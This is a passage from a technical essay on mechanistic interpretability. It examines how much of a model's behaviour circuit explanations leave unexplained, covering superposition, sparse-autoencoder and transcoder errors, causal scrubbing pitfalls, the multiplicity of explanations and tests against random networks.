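We learn more from the kind of mistake the model makes. When Feucht and colleagues removed just two neurons, both with period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. The other neurons evidently still encoded roughly how large the answer was. This fits the algorithmic account well, although we would expect the same result from a bag of heuristics that included one general rule about odd and even numbers.

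The remainder in their experiment is harder to interpret. When only the 28 neurons remained active in the layer, most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, but overlooking range rules for large numbers could leave the same remainder. To distinguish these explanations, one could fit a wave to each neuron's activity on sums below 100 and check whether it predicts the neuron's activity on larger sums, since a rule for one fixed range would not extend in this way.

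Llama answers "what month is six months after August?" by first calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred this internal sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model became more likely to answer 14, but also 114. Questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the model may not have represented one. An error of exactly 100 is easier to explain with periodic signals than with many unrelated rules.

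A model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong final answer. In 63% of transfers from month questions the model got wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?", the internal sum was right, but the model had failed to convert it into a month.

### A map of Manhattan

A model's failures on unfamiliar inputs may suggest that it relies on heuristics even when its internal representation is accurate. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. 99% of the best model's turns were legal, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was badly wrong. They concluded that the model had not come close to learning the real map.

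Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect from the model's activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To test whether the model also represents the streets between intersections, they inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's representation grew most. For 77% of the streets they tested, it was the correct next intersection.

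The model also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this signal, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. This result is expected if the map and the direction signal are separate parts of a general method, each used on many routes.

In the test that had produced the distorted map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training, and the model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these mistakes to a weak signal for the taxi's current position and interference from the representations of other intersections. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely, which suggests that the model had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it.

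## Can overlapping features account for the remainder?

A language model represents many features, which are properties of the text such as "this is in French" or "the subject is plural". A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose one neuron responds to both French text and phone numbers. Few passages contain both, so later layers can usually use other neurons to distinguish them.

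Superposition could leave a remainder because heads and neurons are too coarse as units. Suppose one neuron carries both a phone-number feature and a French feature. If a researcher studying how the model continues phone numbers keeps that neuron, the French feature comes into the circuit too, and the hypothesis explains only part of what the neuron does. Cutting the neuron removes some of the phone-number signal. If the model spreads that signal evenly over 500 neurons, a circuit with 100 of them contains only a fifth of it, and the other 400 look like a long tail of small contributions. A circuit made of features would need only the phone-number feature to represent the same signal.

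Superposition also causes interference, where features that share directions have unwanted effects on each other. For example, French text might make the model behave slightly as if the text contained a phone number. Choosing better units doesn't remove this effect, because it is part of how the model computes.

### A neuron that computes two squares

In the appendix to its causal scrubbing post, Redwood Research analysed interference in a very small model. The task is to compute a·x₁² + b·x₂², but the model has only one neuron, which squares a weighted sum of the two inputs:

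(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² = c²·x₁² + d²·x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

The task requires the first two terms on the right. The third, the cross term, is interference. The inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a and b are similar and the inputs are usually zero, training makes both c and d nonzero, so the neuron represents both inputs.

For example, let a, b, c and d all equal 1, and let each input be 0 in 96% of cases, 5 in 2% and −5 in 2%. The neuron gives the right answer unless both inputs are nonzero, which happens 0.16% of the time. In those cases it is off by 50, so its average squared loss is 0.0016 × 50² = 4. If it ignored x₂, its loss would be 25.

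The proposed explanation is that the two wanted terms do the work and the cross term is noise. To test it, causal scrubbing keeps the wanted terms and takes the cross term from a random other example. The table shows the result for two possible draws:

| x₁, x₂ | Right answer | Original output | With a borrowed cross term of 0 | With a borrowed cross term of −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | −25 |
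| 5, 5 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 5, −5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Individual outputs change a lot, and some become negative, which is impossible for a neuron that squares its input. But the average loss is still 4, because the scrubbed model is wrong by 50 equally often, but on different examples. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss.

The same holds for other weights. The average squared loss is

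average of (error in the wanted terms)² + average of (cross term)²

Multiplying the two errors together would normally add a third part, but it averages to zero because the inputs are independent and have mean zero. Taking the cross term from another example leaves both remaining averages unchanged. This argument relies on squared loss. With next-token loss, uncorrelated errors aren't enough, and the interference would generally have to be independent of everything else that affects the prediction.

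The result also fails if the model compensates for the interference. Suppose a later component detects that both inputs are nonzero and subtracts half of the cross term, so the original model's loss is 1. In the scrubbed model, the correction is still computed from the real inputs, but the cross term comes from another example, so the loss rises to 5. This rise is a real remainder because the hypothesis omits the correction.

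A careless test can also make interference look less harmful than it is. If a researcher splits the cross term into two equal halves and resamples them separately, the halves partly cancel and the loss falls from 4 to 2. This drop could hide damage elsewhere in the model.

Redwood Research proposed handling superposition in real models the same way, by rewriting the model as components that each have one meaning, plus an error term that the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The explanation then has to be as large as the model would be if no features overlapped. Causal scrubbing can test such a rewrite but doesn't help find one.

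### Should a score count random interference?

Much of the disagreement over whether to score a hypothesis by average loss or by KL divergence comes from this example. Average loss shows no remainder here, even though the average squared difference between the original and scrubbed outputs is 8, twice the model's own loss. KL divergence, like squared difference, compares outputs directly, so it would count this kind of change as a remainder.

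Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that researchers shouldn't have to explain random interference. He thinks the exact pattern of a model's random errors won't help them understand why it performs well or whether it will still do so on new data.

Commenters objected that a single average discards real differences in behaviour. One imagined a network that has learned to output sin(x) but is tested on unusual data where the right answer is always 0. A hypothesis that made the network output cos(x) would have the same average squared loss, so it would seem perfect even though the outputs were very different. Another participant replied that to explain the sine wave, a researcher should measure the distance from a sine wave. They added that even matching outputs can mislead, because a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) has three components, but a circuit with only the first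 gives identical outputs.

I think Shlegeris is right that random errors don't need an explanation if the question is about average performance on the same data. His claim about new data seems too strong, because the loss from interference depends on how often the features occur together. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the new data, the neuron would make its error of 50 in 4% of cases instead of 0.16%, and the loss would rise from 4 to 100. A researcher who had dismissed the cross term as noise would not have predicted this.

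Neither score can show that an error is random. The average loss might stay the same because the hypothesis left out only noise, or because gains on some inputs offset losses on others. A large KL divergence might come from noise or from a missing mechanism. It therefore makes sense to report both scores and to check whether the changed outputs occur on a recognisable kind of input.

### Circuits made of learned features

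Researchers can try to avoid coarse units by building circuits from learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activation = sum of active features + constant + error

An autoencoder's error is the part of an activation it fails to reproduce. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, but the errors still made up 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

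That percentage is a poor measure of how much the errors matter. When the researchers replaced the residual stream in one layer with a reconstruction that captured 96% of the variation, the loss rose by 0.55 nats. In another layer, a reconstruction that captured only 92% raised it by 0.24 nats. The first reconstruction still "recovered" 94% of the loss because recovery was measured against the very high loss from setting the whole residual stream to zero.

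Marks and colleagues added the errors to the circuit as error nodes. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes achieved most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to achieve half. Machine-learning researchers also rated the important agreement features as more interpretable, at 62 out of 100 compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons.

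This seems like good evidence that coarse units inflate circuits, though the comparison is not entirely fair. An error node is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number, so an error node can carry much more information. Marks and colleagues also counted individual entries in the MLP layers' output vectors as neurons, and these units made circuits about 100 times larger in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Features may therefore look better partly because they were compared with an especially poor set of units.

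When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits did much worse, however many features they contained. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The circuit they interpreted in most detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, concludes that "the interpretable part of the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder."

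The features were still important, since ablating just a few from the full model eliminated its performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. So the errors weren't enough for the task on their own, although the model also needed them to perform well.

### Is the error noise or missing structure?

If the error is noise, replacing it with the error from a random other prompt should leave the average loss about the same. A rise in loss would suggest that the error carries information about the current prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the replacement error also pushed the model towards the answer to the prompt it came from.

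*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports preliminary evidence of this kind from Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. The task was again subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. When the researchers ablated the residual stream's error nodes at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

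They had suspected that the earlier errors contain intermediate steps in computing the later features, perhaps spread over several layers so that an autoencoder trained on one layer misses them. The recovery fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. By layer 18, a few features already represent whether the subject is plural, so restoring them may just give the model the answer. The errors might also keep activations within their normal range without containing any missing features.

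The researchers had a better reason to think the errors contain information. When they replaced an error with the one from a matching sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number, the model became more likely to choose the other verb form. If the errors only kept activations within their normal range, swapping them probably wouldn't have this effect consistently.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looked more broadly for structure in the errors of autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation explained 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A separate linear function explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's size.

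They also compared autoencoders of different sizes. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function couldn't predict stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed. The predictable part shrank. This suggests that the predictable part contains features that larger dictionaries can learn, and that the other part may remain however large the dictionaries become.

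To test whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error differ, the researchers trained new autoencoders on each. These left 54% of the predictable part and 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained, and the features from the predictable part were about five points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. A more powerful method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the unpredictable part.

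The remainder can be structured without being predictable. In the two-input example, the inputs determine the cross term completely, but no linear function of them can predict it. Interference would therefore fall into the unpredictable part, and so might a real mechanism that combines two features.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that the unpredictable part contains missing features. An autoencoder can also make mistakes, such as activating a feature that isn't present, and adding back the error corrects those too.

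Researchers have previously inferred too much from the size of the damage. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that autoencoder errors harm a model more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this difference disappears if the random changes point from one real activation towards another. Ordinary random directions are too weak a baseline because the model is less sensitive to them.

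### The error nodes in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, the basis for the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also depend on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

They first tested transcoders without correcting for errors. In a small 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a 30-million-feature transcoder in Haiku.

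To draw a graph for a particular prompt, researchers then add the transcoder's exact error back at every layer and token position. The corrected model matches the original perfectly, but this doesn't show that the explanation is good, because even a useless transcoder would match once its larger errors were added back. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the errors are specific to the input, so the match holds only for that prompt.

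Two scores measure how much a graph relies on its error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through nodes that aren't error nodes.

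The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score because errors can enter at every step. If each node gets 90% of its input from features and tokens, the completeness score is 0.90, but over a five-step path only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence avoids errors.

*Cross-Layer TopK* also presents a new method that lets a model's layers share a budget of active features, and tests it on 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports approximate scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Ameisen and colleagues' scores in this table are for one example prompt:

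| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, fixed budget for each layer | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, shared budget | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| *CLT-Forge*, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The table shows that error nodes still carry a substantial share of the influence in 2026. Because the models and prompts differ, the results can't be used to rank the methods or to infer steady progress.

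Some of that share may depend on the length of the paths rather than the quality of the features. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. A cross-layer feature can replace a whole chain of similar features, which leaves fewer steps where errors can enter. But if the original model uses such a chain, the graph describes a different mechanism, so a graph with a higher replacement score can be a less accurate description of the model.

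A graph can also score high despite a large omission. The graphs take the attention patterns from the original model and don't explain them. When Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later has to complete "Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it, even though choosing where to attend is the central step in induction.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested whether the corrected model responds to changes as the original does, by altering activations in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. A graph can also contain too many error nodes to explain a behavior. For a malware request written in scrambled text, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error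 nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

Interference also makes it harder to read a circuit from the transcoder's weights. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features can have a strong connection even though they are never active together, and such a connection has no effect on the model's behaviour. Weighting connections by how often the features are active together removes many of these, but it can also remove a real connection through which one feature keeps another inactive.

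It is still uncertain how much better learned features are than ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, but another common type of transcoder did not. If neurons sometimes do as well as transcoders, superposition probably isn't the main reason for every large neuron circuit.

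### The cost of proving that noise is harmless

Even if the error is small and looks random, it can be very hard to prove that it never matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations of a model to prove a minimum accuracy. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models attend much more strongly to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to.

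One way to prove how accurate a model is would be to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once, and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. It is like an ablation in which the replacement values are always the most damaging ones possible. The table gives the average results:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
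|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Treat the model's main paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The drop to 70% comes from assumptions the shorter proofs must make about the parts they don't cover.

The explanation of attention was extremely good by ordinary standards. In the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives, the component that tracks the number's size was about 620 times larger than the next largest. But this matrix is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

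If 64 unrelated errors are each either 1 or −1, their total is typically about 8 in magnitude, but it could be 64. A resampling test measures something like the typical total, while a proof has to allow for 64 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues found ways to bound some of the errors that take less computation. In one proof, a better method of bounding the leftover part of one path raised the guaranteed accuracy from about 0.0003% to 63%. But they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers.

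The disagreement about noise is therefore partly about what the explanation is for. Researchers can resample the errors and leave them unexplained if they want to know why the model does well on average, but not if they want a guarantee for every input. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about typical cases, which would take much less computation but could miss errors that happen to be correlated.

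## How can a wrong hypothesis recover nearly all the loss?

A hypothesis can be false even if it leaves little of the loss unexplained. Some tests ranked a damaged circuit above the correct one, and even a careful test can give a false hypothesis a perfect score. The easiest way to see why is to run causal scrubbing on small programs that researchers already understand, as one group did in 2023.

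One program added four digits from left to right, and the group tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The true order gave a loss of 0, and the loss rose as the hypothesis got more of the additions wrong. But false hypotheses about two other programs scored perfectly.

### Gains on some inputs can hide losses on others

In the simpler case, the task is to report whether two bits differ (the XOR function), but the model just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

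| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Original error | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps lower the error on two inputs by exactly as much as they raise it on the other two. These changes cancel, so the average error is 0.5 before and after, and there is no remainder.

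This model does no better than chance, so one might dismiss the example. The other program is much better at its task. It receives three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, and it should add all four. It does, but then adds 2 by mistake, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the final number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, which gives

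error = 2 + borrowed final number − real final number

The error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an error of about 6. The hypothesis therefore recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss, even though it leaves out one of the four inputs.

Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes. Without the extra 2, the same swaps would raise the average error from 0 to 1, because no input would have an error to reduce. Language models never predict ordinary text perfectly, so cancellation is always possible. A real example is the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, whose explanation scored much better on the average change in loss than on the average absolute change.

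A different loss function may reveal the problem, but not always clearly. In the second example, the average squared error rises from 4 to 6. With shuffled labels it would be about 55, so loss recovered would still be 96%.

The stricter score from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which averages absolute differences, is a more reliable remedy. It gives a change in error of 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second, so neither hypothesis looks perfect any longer. Taking the absolute difference for each swap works best, because the differences from separate swaps on the same input can also cancel.

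### Should the test use the most damaging swaps?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said he regrets presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He now prefers to describe it as a way to compute a strong prediction that a hypothesis makes, which is that making all the swaps it permits together will leave the average loss unchanged. If the loss changes, the hypothesis has a problem. But passing this demanding check doesn't prove the hypothesis true, because a false hypothesis can make the same correct prediction.

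A true hypothesis also implies that any smaller set of permitted swaps is harmless. Shlegeris therefore suggested letting an adversary choose the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. The adversary can forbid some swaps, but the remaining ones are still random. A harsher version picks the single most damaging replacement for each input. The two versions give different results on the examples above:

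| False hypothesis | Original error | All permitted swaps | Adversary forbids some swaps | Worst swap for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model returns the second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Model ignores the final number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first example, the adversary forbids the swaps that helped, which are those made when the second bit is 1. This doesn't work in the second example, because the borrowed final numbers in any group the adversary chooses have the same average as the real ones. The average error therefore stays at 2, and only the harsher version catches the mistake.

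But the harsher version also penalizes hypotheses for leaving out harmless noise. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes two squares, randomly swapping the interference term left the loss at 4. If the experimenter always chose the worst interference term, the loss would be 2,500. A worst-case score helps find inputs where a hypothesis fails, but it is a poor measure of how wrong the hypothesis is overall.

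### One function, two algorithms

A hypothesis can also correctly identify what a part of a network computes but be wrong about how it does so. In the third synthetic case, a program takes two numbers, x and y, between 1 and 9 and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis is that it checks whether x is greater than y. For these numbers the two checks always agree, so the scrubbed loss is 0.

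Two procedures that give the same output for every input are extensionally equivalent. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both sort a list but use different steps. The hypothesis "this part sorts the list" is true of both, so a perfect score does not show that the network uses the particular algorithm the researcher had in mind.

The usual advice is to break the hypothesis into finer steps. Shlegeris points out that if a hypothesis specifies the stages of quicksort and the model uses mergesort, scrubbing will reveal the mismatch, because the two algorithms produce different intermediate results. The 91% induction hypothesis lacked this detail because it left several heads' computation intact without specifying what they did.

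But finer steps don't help with the reciprocals. Suppose the hypothesis adds that one node holds x and another holds y, when they really hold 1/x and 1/y. Scrubbing swaps the first node's activation only between inputs with the same x. Those inputs also have the same 1/x, so every swap is still harmless.

The two descriptions are equivalent only for the inputs that the researcher tested. If x is 2 and y is −3, x is greater than y but 1/x is not less than 1/y, so a researcher who relied on the simpler description would get this case wrong.

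### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is small enough to check every possible circuit. They found:

| What they counted | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the right answer on every test input when it runs alone | 85 |
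| Interpretations of those circuits | Each neuron acts as a logic gate that fits the interpretation of the neurons feeding it | 45,543 |
| Ways to locate two candidate algorithms in the network | Swapping a neuron's value changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts | 159 |

The first two rows follow the common approach of finding a circuit and then working out what it does. The third starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer, even though every explanation counted here had a perfect score.

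Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network from the paper, one circuit had 24 interpretations. Call its last two hidden neurons P and Q. One interpretation is that the output is "not P", and another is that it is "Q and not P". These disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on a real input. But an experimenter could tell them apart by creating that combination, taking P from the input 01 and Q from the input 11. The requirement in the second row doesn't involve such swaps, so it can't distinguish them.

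Relabelling also inflates the number of algorithms that pass. In that second network, four of 56 possible algorithms passed the swap test. Two of these differ only in whether they describe one neuron as detecting "both inputs are 1" or "not both". Other differences are real, such as which of two neurons detects whether at least one input is 1.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but many remained. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

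These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

### Two circuits for the same sentences

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for rival circuits in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, the researchers searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the correct name on every prompt.

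Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections, and the actual overlap is only about twice that. The paper concludes that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation, which would distinguish them from backups that matter only after an ablation.

One of the paper's results makes this harder to accept. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed too. The search trained each circuit to do the task on its own, so it may have built a working circuit from parts that the intact model doesn't use that way.

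More than one explanation can also be partly true. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research in which models run several algorithms for the same task in parallel. It would then be wrong to name a single algorithm, and better to ask how much each one contributes.

### Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

The hypotheses so far have named particular neurons, heads or connections. But a network may store a variable, such as whether a sum carries a one, across many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates so that one coordinate holds the variable. They swap that coordinate's value between two inputs, convert the activations back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the hypothesized algorithm. This is the usual way to test for causal abstraction, which holds when interventions on the network and on the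 algorithm have matching effects.

Training a map adds another way for a wrong hypothesis to fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. A complex enough map can then encode which two inputs a swap combines and convert that information into an activation that gives the algorithm's answer, even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

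Their experiments on Pythia language models show that this can happen in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for the indirect object task that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complex map, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time even in randomly initialised models, which can't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, followed the model's ability much more closely.

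The fit broke down when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training prompts. This suggests testing maps on new names, since a map that captures a real variable should still work on them. The failure also limits what the proof means in practice, because the proof only guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that one learned from limited data will generalise.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem completely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how simple maps can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one direction in a model's activations shows whether the subject of a sentence is "man" or "woman", and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can link the two directions, so that swapping in a feminine subject also pushes the activation towards a plural verb. The swap test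 then seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", even though a subject's gender doesn't affect the verb's number in English.

They trained a map that did this in Pythia-1B, and it worked on held-out sentences. That hypothesis is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the ones column, and a benchmark included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. If so, replacing the carry with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They couldn't find such a variable using rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found one that produced the predicted changes.

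Two further checks suggest that the model wasn't using the carry signal. First, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas in a real case of number agreement the two directions could line up. Second, removing both dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on the carry signal, removing it should have done much more damage, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden some of the effect.

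Researchers who train a map should report both swap and ablation results, because a successful swap shows that a variable can control the output, while ablation tests whether the model needs it.

### Does causal abstraction still tell us anything?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They think the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, and that the best guide is how well the explanation predicts behaviour and generalises. Even a modest restriction on the maps can be informative. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, researchers couldn't match the expected algorithm to sets of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the neurons' activations.

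They also question whether the best hypothesis is always the one that fits perfectly. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as identical. A second algorithm that includes this mistake would fit perfectly. The simple algorithm leaves a remainder, but it may predict the network's behaviour better on new objects, and it lets us describe the exception as an error. If we always chose the hypothesis with the smallest remainder, we would write every quirk of the network into the algorithm.

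This seems right, but it means a swap score alone can't settle the question. Two researchers who disagree about which maps to allow could run the same experiments and reach different conclusions.

### Testing explanations on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

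Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They cite convincing explanations of random networks from nearly every popular method, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction. In their own example, they replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones. A simple classifier using the model's activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

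Their most direct remedy is to apply the same method to many randomly initialised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network scores better than all of them.

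They tried this control on classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and it ruled out some findings but not others. In the trained BERT, every layer predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In Pythia-160M, the final layers contained significantly more information about where places are than layers with random weights did.

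They didn't run it on circuits, although the same formula would work with faithfulness as the score. The result would depend on the choice of random network. In the Pythia experiment, they randomised the layers but kept the trained token embeddings, which already contain some geographical information, so a fully random network would have been a weaker baseline.

Even so, Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is correct. The second-bit hypothesis, for example, would still be wrong even if it passed by scoring badly on a thousand random networks.

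More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report every explanation that fits about equally well, much as pollsters report a margin of error. If these explanations imply different results for an untested swap, that swap is the obvious next experiment.

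## How much model capability does the remainder represent?

A hypothesis about a whole language model could pass these checks, recover 98% of the loss, and still leave out most of what distinguishes the model from a much weaker one, because very simple statistics already account for most of the improvement from random guessing to good prediction.

*Dmitry's Koan*, by Dmitry Vaintrob, illustrates this with n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. An n-gram model counts which tokens followed each run in a large collection of text and predicts from those counts. It uses no neural network and fits on a personal computer. Vaintrob points out that runs of up to three or four tokens account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a Llama model with around 80 billion parameters. But an n-gram model predicts text worse than GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer,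 so it clearly doesn't explain Llama.

The losses in this table are invented, but they show how a scale that starts at random guessing squeezes good models together:

| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 0% |
| N-gram model | 4.0 | 77% |
| Small transformer | 3.0 | 89% |
| Larger transformer | 2.2 | 98% |
| Strong model | 2.0 | 100% |

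Buck Shlegeris made a similar objection in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, noting that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from a mean-ablation baseline to GPT-4. Neel Nanda asked whether it would help to measure the share of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the percentage. In the table, using the small transformer as the baseline would lower the larger transformer's score from 98% to 80%, but the gap would still be 0.2 nats. To judge whether 0.2 nats is a lot, we need to know what it takes to reduce the loss by that much.

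### Converting loss into training compute

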